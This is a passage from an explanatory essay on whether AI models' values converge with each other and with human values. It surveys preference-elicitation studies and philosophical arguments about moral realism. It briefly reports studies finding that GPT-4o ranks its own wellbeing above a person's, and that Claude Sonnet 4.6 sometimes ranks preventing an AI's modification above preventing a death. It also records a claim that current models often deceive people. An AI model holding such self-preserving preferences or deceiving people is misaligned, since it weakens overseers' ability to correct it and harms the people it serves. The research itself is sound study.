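They then summarised the choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more a model prefers the outcome. Models do not always answer the same question in the same way, so the utility of an outcome x varies along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

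P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For example, if x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A program finds the means and variances that best fit the observed choices. The researchers then check the result against choices they left out of the fitting.

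Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a vector and compared models by computing the cosine between their vectors. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families. The researchers call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data cause it.

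Some of this rise could occur even if the models' underlying preferences had always been equally similar. Weaker models answer less consistently, and this noise makes their measured preferences look less alike. If two models had identical underlying preferences, their measured utilities would correlate at about 0.5 if noise accounted for half the variation in each, and at about 0.95 if it accounted for 5%. Models can also look alike overall because a varied list of outcomes contains many easy comparisons, such as ranking a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war.

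Preferences that look sensible overall can still contain trade-offs that few people would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. If a = 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, ten lives in the first are worth one in the second, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For GPT-4o, the curves implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

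### Agreement on everyday dilemmas

For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, wrote possible actions for each request. Each action expressed one of ten values, such as security, tradition, power or benevolence, from a widely used psychological theory. The researchers arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each.

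Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions. Huang and colleagues built a profile of each model from how often it chose each of ten values. The correlation between any two models' profiles was 0.99 or higher. They also analysed the answers of 47 Americans to about 107 questions each. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, but the people's average profile and the models' average profile had a correlation of 0.99.

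People and models also completed a questionnaire about how much they resemble people with various priorities. The values they declared correlated only weakly with the values behind their choices (0.41 for people and 0.32 for models). A model's description of its values is therefore a poor guide to the advice it will give.

Two models can have the same profile without agreeing on any particular case. Suppose one recommends the secure option to Ann and the kind option to Ben, while the other does the reverse. Each chooses security once and kindness once, but they disagree both times. Correlation also doesn't measure the strength of preferences. If all of a model's preferences are five times as strong as a person's but in the same direction, the correlation is still 1. Huang and colleagues report that the models' scores were larger than people's.

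Sample size explains part of the contrast between uniform models and varied people. If someone chooses a value 10% of the time, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points after 107 questions and about a quarter of a point after 15,000. When participants were asked a duplicate question, they repeated their earlier answer only 69% of the time. Their measured profiles would therefore differ somewhat even if they all had the same values.

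The models could also agree because of how the answer options were written. If the action that GPT-4o or Qwen-2.5 wrote for "power" was usually bad advice, most sensible advisers would avoid it, whatever their values. Two experts correctly identified the value an action was meant to represent about 91% of the time, so the intended values were clear, but the options may not have been equally reasonable.

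*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,728 dilemmas whose two options came from Reddit posts. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. GPT-4o identified the value behind each option, and human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of its labels. Models from American and Chinese developers can therefore favour the same values even when no model invented the options.

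Disagreement is much easier to find in cases designed to produce it. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, somebody about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models replied, and another model graded how strongly each reply favoured each value.

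Of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two of the twelve models. Only one of the 66 possible pairs had to disagree for a request to count, but more than 70,000 requests, nearly a quarter, divided most of the models. Priorities also differed consistently by developer. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency.

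These results are compatible with the near-perfect correlations that Huang and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues had models choose from a fixed set of options and averaged thousands of choices, while Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined open-ended replies to users with strong wishes, one request at a time. Models may rank values in the same order and still differ in how much of one value they give up for another.

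### Closer to the average person, or further away?

As models improve, they could agree more with one another while moving either towards human judgements or away from them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that they moved away. The study uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated 116 short descriptions of misdeeds from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). One of the breaches of loyalty is an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

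Kirgis gave 21 models from six developers the same descriptions of misdeeds that Americans had judged. The models ranked the kinds of misdeed roughly as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the American average. Models from the same developer also tended to make similar judgments.

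A model can move away from the human average and still be within the range of human values. In earlier research on the same theory, American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the foundations more evenly. The larger models thus moved towards one part of the American population. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar lean when they compared models' preferences about 150 American policies with those of simulated politicians.

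Takemoto (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* that larger models' judgments were closer to people's. The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Researchers collected 40 million human decisions on these dilemmas from 233 countries and territories.

Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as age, species or the number of people at risk, affected whom a model chose to spare. If it spares the young in 75% of cases and the old in 25%, the effect of age is 0.5. The nine effects form a vector, and D is its distance from the vector for all the human participants combined. Across 75 versions of models, from 0.27 billion to a trillion weights, the trend was

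D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of weights. A model ten times as large would be at 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79 times the distance, a reduction of about 21%. To halve the distance, developers would need a model 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as large. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller ones.

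The choice of human baseline can explain why Kirgis and Takemoto reached opposite results. Kirgis compared models' ratings of everyday misdeeds with an average of Americans, while Takemoto compared models' life-and-death choices with an average of people around the world. A model can move closer to one average and further from the other. The worldwide average also may not describe the people of any country.

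Both methods also leave out how much people disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier Moral Machine study by Takemoto in which larger models closely matched people's overall preferences but applied them almost without exception, while people's responses were more mixed. If 75% of people would spare the younger person, a model that always does so matches the majority but never gives the answer the other 25% would.

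Models may also reach the same verdict as most people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models 500 moral questions and asked for reasons as well as verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of the questions. On average, two of these models agreed with each other on 91%.

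For everyday wrongs, respondents could select several reasons from a list of ten, such as harm, justice and disrespect. The overlap between two respondents is the number of reasons both selected divided by the number that at least one selected. If one selects harm and justice and the other selects harm and disrespect, the overlap is 1/3. The average overlap was 0.69 between these three models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models, though the last figure also covers some weaker open models. The three leading models gave much more similar reasons for their verdicts than people did. However, the human answers came from a pool of only five annotators, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

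### The range of human values

The largest comparison of language models with the range of human values, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), covers 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw ordinary chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among several replies. The researchers had prepared replies that differed on two dimensions used in the World Values Survey, which run from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

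In each country, people's scores centred roughly on the balanced replies but spread widely in every direction. The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies to the same requests. In English, almost all the models scored on the secular side of one dimension and the self-expressive side of the other. Only 41% of people had scores at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest model scores. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it was right on 80 to 91% of the examples the researchers had labelled.

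The models in this study agreed with one another, but their answers did not match the average person's and left out much of the range of human views. So the 0.99 correlation with the average person that Huang and colleagues found does not carry over to other ways of measuring values. Huang and colleagues had Americans choose among actions that expressed ten broad values, while Zhang, Milli and colleagues looked for particular divisions that surveys find around the world.

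The models could express other values when asked. When researchers sampled four replies from a model without asking for diversity, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply, and 30% included one that stressed survival. When they asked for four replies representing diverse values, these shares rose to 60% and 53%. The models had evidently learned about values that they rarely expressed by default, so a model may have a good concept of many people's values while its usual advice reflects the values of only some of them.

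A model that answers in a community's language does not necessarily adopt that community's values. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. For one collection of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers with the judgments of people who spoke each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

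A poorer command of some languages may explain part of this difference, but the models were not just applying local values less accurately. In dilemmas that originated in Chinese, they agreed with the Chinese judgements slightly more often when they answered in Russian or English than when they answered in Chinese. Farid and colleagues also analysed the explanations from one of the better models. Reasoning about consequences dominated in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. The explanations varied less across languages than the verdicts did, and only partly matched local values.

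### Whether the preferences are stable

All these comparisons assume that a model has preferences stable enough to compare. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this assumption by varying the task in which five models chose between outcomes. They used 50 outcomes like those in Mazeika and colleagues' study. Sometimes they asked a model only to choose, and sometimes it had to choose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

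The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and some of the least stable rankings concerned human lives. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts it did so for none.

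A ratio of utilities can change greatly when one of them is close to zero, so the most extreme shifts may mean little, but the changes in rank do not have this problem. They also went well beyond the effect of wording. In a similar experiment about countries, Llama 3.3 70B changed its preferences significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts, but in only 10% of tests that just rephrased the question. GPT-4o's exchange of ten American lives for one Japanese life is therefore best read as a result for one kind of question, not as a fixed rate that the model would apply everywhere.

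Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Incoherent Values?*, arguing that researchers can fit utilities to almost any fixed set of choices. They therefore think a better test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. For example, a set might run from a drug that slightly eases an illness to one that cures it. Models then chose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed against one of those 30 outcomes if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a model would pass if it chose the seven versions, from worst to best, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%,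 65%, 75% and 90% of the time, but would fail if the rate dropped from 50% for the fourth version to 45% for the fifth.

GPT-5.4 passed 41% of these comparisons when it answered immediately and 59% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54% and 74%, which contradicts the claim that models' values become more coherent simply because the models get larger. Failing the test does not mean that a model chooses at random, since a single different answer in 20 trials can turn a pass into a failure. But the results do show that a utility function can predict a model's choices among the original outcomes well and still predict its choices among slightly different outcomes poorly.

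Even stable rankings may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the utilities researchers fit to models' choices and how the models behave when the same outcomes are used as incentives. It also describes earlier work in which measured preferences predicted a model's donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks.

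A model's preferences also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) searched the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B for a direction that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Pushing the activity along this direction changed the model's choices, so the direction affects them and doesn't just record what a task is about. When the model played an evil character, the direction's response to tasks changed sign. The network seems to use the same internal scale for the helpful assistant's preferences and the evil character's. Finding such a scale in two models would not show that they have the same values, because the same scale can represent opposite preferences.

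### Moral concepts before post-training

Models might agree about values because of what they learn from predicting text, or because of post-training, the later training on sample answers and ratings. Researchers can separate the two causes by studying base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined base and post-trained versions of models from four families, some developed in the West and some in China. For each of five moral foundations, they averaged the network's vectors for scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios:

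v = mean of f(x) over loyalty scenarios − mean of f(x) over the others

The result is a direction for loyalty in the network's representations. The researchers then measured how far the vectors for Reddit posts, which people had labelled with moral foundations, pointed in each direction. The directions separated the posts in much the same way as the human labels. The base models already had this structure, and post-training changed only parts of it. Adding one of the directions to a network's activity shifted its moral judgements predictably, so the network uses these representations.

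*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied how such directions relate to one another in three base models with up to about 7 billion weights. For each of six moral foundations, a simple classifier learned to tell moral sentences from similar neutral ones, and the classifier's weights gave a direction. The six directions would coincide if the models had only a general concept of morality, and would be at right angles if the six concepts had nothing in common.

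The average cosine between the directions for the moral foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75°. The average for a comparison set of non-moral concepts was 0.013, almost a right angle. The models therefore distinguish the foundations but also represent something the foundations have in common. This common part may be partly emotional, since moral sentences tend to be more emotive than neutral ones.

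The directions did not fall into the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts: care, fairness and liberty in one, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which belong to different groups. However, the test was weak because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

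This evidence favours a modest form of convergence. Base models from several developers represent moral concerns that people also recognise, before they are trained as assistants. But the models learned these concepts from human writing, and a representation of loyalty does not determine how much weight loyalty should get against honesty. Most of the preference studies measure that kind of weighting.

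### How post-training selects among values

Base models seem to keep more of the variety in human opinion than assistants do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with the distribution of people's answers. Models' answers were closer to people's before post-training than afterwards, when the models put almost all their probability on one or two options. A model that spreads its probability evenly will look fairly similar to any divided population, even if it has learned nothing about that population's views. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, and concluded that the spread explained some of the similarity but perhaps not all of it.

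Post-training can also make a single answer cover more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that the base version of Llama 2 usually answered a contested question with "yes" or "no", while the post-trained version more often presented both sides. But its answers also varied less from one attempt to the next.

Most of the change in a model's expressed values seems to come from training it to imitate sample answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers did little to alter the resulting values. In the usual datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values, so they provide little signal for changing the model's.

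Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the values in the training data. They used three base models and survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They made eleven sets of training examples, increasing one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

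The models exaggerated the imbalance on questions covered in training. If 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, for instance, the trained models gave that answer in more than 70% of the cases where they sided with either group. The preference also spread, less strongly, to questions outside the training data. The exaggeration was smaller when models reasoned before answering, and it depended on the training methods and their order. Exaggerating the imbalance is close to giving the majority's answer about Ann's promise every time, and it could make models more uniform than the people whose opinions they learned from.

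A preference acquired in this way can be hard to remove. Further training to imitate a balanced set of answers brought the models back to the middle. But training on balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed them little, and a model with an extreme preference needed data that clearly favoured the other group.

These experiments bear on a disagreement about why current models have similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from the text used in pretraining, while Huang and colleagues attribute it to post-training. Researchers could test this by measuring the same preferences in each model before and after post-training, but base models often answer direct questions unreliably, which is why Takemoto largely left them out. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining supplies the moral concepts and that post-training strongly influences which values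 a model favours by default.

Models can also acquire preferences from one another. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues used their trained models as teachers, including for students from other model families. The students took on the teachers' preferences even when the training data contained no explicit questions of opinion. If two developers distill the same teacher, their models could therefore agree about values, but that agreement would be evidence only of their common source. If the teacher had learned from a different mixture of opinions, the students would probably have agreed on something else.

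## Whether goodness is something learners would converge on

Current language models may agree about values only because they share human text, training methods and teachers. But for premise 3 to hold, human values, or the things they are about, must be part of the structure of the world.

### The things people care about

Wentworth later explained that his 70% estimate about simple representations of human values covered only the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He has since raised it to at least 85%. He is less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ so widely between distant cultures.

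Suppose a town can build a clinic only by felling an old oak. Ann wants the clinic and Ben wants to keep the oak. They share the concepts their disagreement requires, such as oaks, clinics, illness and shade. A system with the same concepts could follow the dispute and predict the results of either decision. But the concepts don't determine how many treated patients an oak is worth. Two learners could therefore share every concept that human values depend on and still value quite different things.

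Whether a system can learn human values depends on its data. A learner that studied modern people buying, voting, suing and mourning would probably form variables for what they value, because those variables help predict much else. A learner that studied only stars, rocks and weather would have no use for them, and one that studied medieval people would learn medieval values. It would have been hard to predict predators and prey from the lifeless Earth, or luxury and religious duty from predators and prey.

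This fits the modest reading of premise 3 and counts against the ambitious one, in which learners would arrive at human values without learning from humans. The modest reading may be enough for a system trained on human text, since children also pick up most of their values from the people around them. The ambitious reading needs a further reason to expect agreement, and philosophers have offered several.

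### Moral truth as something to discover

One possible reason is that there are moral truths to find. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that some facts about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. On this view, slavery would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, even after long reflection. A realist can argue for convergence as follows:

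1. Some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.
2. Able inquirers can find out which things these are.
3. Learners that get better at inquiry in general also get better at this kind.

Capable learners would then converge on goodness much as mathematicians in different countries converged on the same facts about prime numbers.

One objection to the idea that learners would converge on goodness is that people have argued about morality for thousands of years without settling it. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a published conversation with Vals, davidad replies that physicists still disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet nobody infers that there are no laws of physics. Disagreement alone therefore proves little, but the parallel is imperfect. Physicists largely agree about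 what kind of observation would settle the matter, while people who disagree about morality often disagree about what would settle it.

Even if realism is true, the second and third steps may fail. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggests in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that the correct ethics would probably seem quite alien to us. People might resist learning it, and those who learned it might have little motivation to follow it.

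An alien ethics would also be a problem for the argument from convergence, because the argument is meant to show convergence on human values. Suppose the moral truth is that we should each care about a stranger's child exactly as much as our own. A system that converged on goodness would then move away from what almost every parent values. To reach premise 3, a realist must add either that human values are already close to the truth or that people would adopt the truth once they saw it.

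### Agreement through reflection

Other philosophers expect convergence without assuming that moral facts are independent of everyone's attitudes. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational, which roughly means having the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that fit together. Smith thinks people who argue about what is right assume that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If that assumption is false, there are no moral facts of the kind they are arguing about. Smith is fairly hopeful that it is true, because moral arguments change people's minds and people who disagree about one moral question usually agree about many others.

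A bolder claim, the convergent morality thesis, is that a sizeable share of possible minds, including ours, would end up wanting roughly the same things if each developed its values as far as it could. Supporters argue that reflection seems to bring thoughtful people's values closer together, and that it would be odd if this happened only among humans.

Minds could agree about a great deal without sharing any final goals. A society that ultimately cares only about making paperclips and one that cares only about making staples would probably both forbid theft and reward honest work, because those rules would help each make more of what it wants. They would still disagree about whether to turn the world's steel into paperclips or staples.

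MacAskill thinks much present human agreement is of this kind. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different purposes can favour them. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences can both support a hospital today. If technology later lets them pursue pleasure or satisfied preferences directly, they may want very different futures. Even two people who care only about pleasure could disagree about which experience is best.

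MacAskill also compares moral reflection to a long walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles. People have done little moral reflection compared with what they might do in future, so the closeness of their moral views now is weak evidence of how close they would end up.

The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together. *Convergence and compromise*, the longer essay that MacAskill summarises, points out that a process can hit a very small target if it homes in on it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers were aiming at flight. Natural selection also produced wings more than once. Both processes had harsh feedback, since bad designs crashed. Moral reflection has no feedback that clear, which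 is a reason to doubt that it homes in on anything, though not proof that it doesn't.

Reflection may bring people's values closer together in some cases but not in others. *Science-informed normativity* replaces the usual question of whether moral facts exist with that of how far values converge or diverge as people's ontologies improve. It gives examples of both. In the example of convergence, an egoist who cares only about her own future pleasure is convinced by the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so that some future people will be partly her. If she starts to care about them too, she moves closer to a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure.

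In the other example, two people both refuse to coerce anyone. They come to think of a human mind as a collection of parts with different aims, and have to decide whether one part coerces the others when it uses guilt to control them. One decides that it does and stops forcing himself to do things, while the other decides that only coercing other people counts. They started with the same value and accepted the same new theory, but ended up further apart. In de Blanc's ontological crises too, the old value does not determine how to extend it to the new theory.

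### What cooperation requires

Some norms might be common because no large society can manage without them. Andrew Critch develops this idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) using the Schelling point, an answer that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. If two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow and can't communicate, they will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon.

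Critch imagines asking beings from every successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when all of them know that they are trying to give the most common answer. He defines stealing very generally, as violating the boundaries of what another agent controls, without permission, in a way that predictably makes control unstable. His argument has three steps:

1. Any civilisation needs fairly stable expectations about who controls what, even if it holds most property in common.
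2. It is hard to describe a working civilisation whose accepted norm is that stealing is good.
3. Very different minds could easily notice this asymmetry, and would expect each other to notice it.

They would therefore answer "bad". Critch stresses that this claim about what such beings would say in this game differs from the claim that stealing is bad. A civilisation could also give the right answer and keep stealing.

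He also warns that simple arguments can mislead. Suppose 10% of the beings favour "good" for a simple reason, 20% favour "bad" for another simple reason, and 70% favour "good" for a reason too complex for us to understand. We would notice only the two simple reasons and probably guess "bad", but most of the beings might settle on "good".

A reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objects that a civilisation that robs its neighbours might say Critch's question combines two different acts, stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders. If we asked about them separately, the common answers might be that the first is bad and the second good. Critch partly anticipated this objection, arguing that such a civilisation already accepts the norm against stealing within its own group and can see that the same reasons apply between groups that want to cooperate. But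 those reasons don't give a strong group any reason to cooperate with a weak one that it can safely rob.

Critch's norms also hold only when other things are equal. "Stealing is bad" means that theft counts against a plan, but it doesn't settle whether a parent may steal medicine for a dying child. So the argument makes it plausible that many kinds of learner would recognise a few considerations, such as theft, broken agreements and mutually beneficial trade, but it gives little reason to expect these learners to weigh them as humans do.

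### The Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that natural selection explains why humans agree with one another about values as much as they do. Most people think that danger to one's life is a reason to avoid something, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. In her view, natural selection would have removed creatures that held the reverse judgements, for example that we owe more to strangers' children than to our own, or that kindness is a reason to do someone harm. An animal that treated danger as a reason to do something would soon die.

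Genes probably don't carry whole judgements of this kind. On Street's account, our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, and humans later built on them through language and reflection. Chimpanzees seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes such tendencies as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, an animal's distaste for bitterness makes it spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it.

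Street thinks this leaves realists with a dilemma:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on human evaluative judgements.
2. According to realists, the evaluative truths do not depend on those judgements or on any other attitudes.
3. If selection had no connection with these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to them, and most of our judgements are probably wrong.
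4. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, biology has a better explanation. Caring for one's children leaves more descendants, whether or not it is good.

She compares the first option to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She concludes that if the evolutionary story is roughly right, evaluative truths must depend on our attitudes.

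Realists can reply that people have reasoned their way past their evolved attitudes, for instance by extending moral concern to foreigners and animals. Street answers that when we reflect, we test some evaluative judgements against others, and selection influenced those as well. Another reply starts from a moral claim, such as that pain is bad. Selection made animals dislike pain because pain usually accompanies injury. If pain is bad, selection led us to a true judgement, though not because the judgement was true. This explains why our judgement matches the moral truth, but only for those who already accept the moral claim.

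The strongest reply may be that the dilemma proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common version of this reply. Evolution also influenced our judgements about what to believe, such as the judgement that past success is a reason to trust a forecast. If Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief, and critics call anti-realism about reasons for belief "crazy talk". A defender of Street can reply that selection favoured accurate beliefs, because an animal that failed to notice a lion got eaten, but nobody has found a similar disadvantage in failing to notice an evaluative truth.

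Premise 3 does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Street's evolutionary premise is plausible even if her conclusion about realism is wrong, and it means that shared ancestry could explain most of the agreement among humans. That agreement would then be weak evidence that learners without our ancestry would share our values, just as agreement among models trained on the same text is weak evidence about learners that weren't trained on it. Heylighen adds that language models have no evolved values and absorb human ones from text, so their agreement with us has the same evolutionary source.

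### An intelligent hive

A species with a different social life would be a better test. Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

Honeybee genetics explains why. Males develop from unfertilised eggs, and a queen often mates with ten or more males. If she has mated with ten, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but to other workers' sons it averages only 0.15. Workers therefore help to spread their own genes when they destroy one another's eggs and leave the queen's to grow, and they do this.

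If such insects evolved language, science and trade between hives, they would need many of our concepts, including injury, food, debt and deceit. If Critch is right, they would also have norms against robbing hives they trade with. But they might regard destroying a sister's eggs as an ordinary duty, and find it bizarre that humans let anyone who wants children have them. They might care as little about an individual's consent as we do about a single cell's. If one worker promised Ben a lift to the airport, they might consider the promise kept if any of her sisters drove him.

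The theories differ on what would happen as the insects reflected. A realist who trusts moral inquiry would expect them to eventually discover that they were wrong about the eggs or that we are wrong about reproduction. Smith's view also requires the two species to agree, if both can become fully rational. Street's evolutionary premise gives no reason to expect this agreement. Critch's argument implies agreement about how hives deal with each other, but leaves open most questions about life within a hive.

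The insects in this example could still learn what humans value. Their anthropologists could study us and predict our moral verdicts accurately, and a language model trained on human text could do the same for theirs. The modest reading of premise 3 requires only this. The ambitious reading requires that a model trained only on the insects' writing and a model trained only on ours would arrive at the same idea of good as they improved. Nobody can run that experiment without a second intelligent species, so confident claims about its result rest on other evidence.

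### Have language models found it already?

The central question in the 2026 dialogue between Alfour and davidad is whether frontier models have begun to find an idea of goodness that learners would converge on. davidad thinks they began to do so between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He argues that the most efficient way to become generally capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and then correcting them by looking for more coherent explanations. He had expected something like this before 2012, but lost confidence after DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman strategists without learning anything about morality.

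Davidad uses "good" to mean a correct way of taking in information and making decisions among many agents with different interests. It includes good intentions, good choices and the niceness of a helpful assistant, though it sometimes conflicts with that niceness, for instance when the user is wrong. He accepts that current models often deceive people. He compares them to a student who has understood differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam, but different ones from before, and who improves with practice.

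Alfour denies that anyone has found out what goodness is. He argues that people reason fairly well about situations close to their ordinary experience, but that their intuitions and moral systems fail badly elsewhere. He thinks models do even worse, giving contradictory moral answers that depend heavily on how a question is phrased. He also thinks a model can learn how we understand good more easily than it can learn what good is. If so, a model could sound increasingly wise to us while only getting better at predicting what we find wise.

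They also disagree about what would count as evidence. davidad gives little weight to existing benchmarks and none to question-and-answer tests. He believes a few people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model well after talking to it for about two hours. Alfour would give more weight to putting models in many realistic moral situations and classifying how they act, or to the judgement of moral experts both sides accept. He worries that anyone who spends 1,000 hours with a system gradually comes to share its associations and tastes. davidad partly concedes this, saying he would have avoided language models if his main concern had been his own epistemic integrity.

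This objection is serious because the judges in davidad's test are the people whose standards the models have had the most opportunity to change. The test would be more convincing if the judges had not used the models before, did not know which model wrote which answer, and had recorded their own verdicts first.

davidad and Alfour come closest to a shared test when davidad compares morality to computing integrals. The idea of an integral is simple, but computing integrals takes a collection of seemingly unrelated tricks, and he would expect aliens to have mostly the same ones. Alfour replies that if morality were like this, we would by now have a standard definition of it and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. davidad answers that people could calculate the area of a circle and the volume of a cone centuries before anyone defined integrals, and that rights, the rule of law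 and better treatment of animals may be moral equivalents of those early results. Alfour doesn't accept these as solutions, because the rights have many exceptions and nobody has a standard design for the rule of law.

Alfour also lists progress that would change his mind, such as solving coordination problems reliably, finding out how best to combine praise and punishment in raising children, and settling some long-standing disputes, like those over euthanasia and prisons, in ways that become common knowledge. davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032, though the answers may take longer to spread. A dated prediction is useful, but people could also stop disagreeing because they all take advice from similar models. Alfour excludes consensus that comes from mass delusion caused by language models, but this only partly rules out that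 possibility.

davidad and Alfour's own conversation shows that convergence is still a long way off. davidad proposes that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first weeks of pregnancy and very great weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour objects to both claims. He says that many people do give weight to the first weeks, and that it seems strange for the moral question to change because someone has invented a better incubator. davidad agrees that the early weeks aren't neutral, but maintains that better incubators do change the question.

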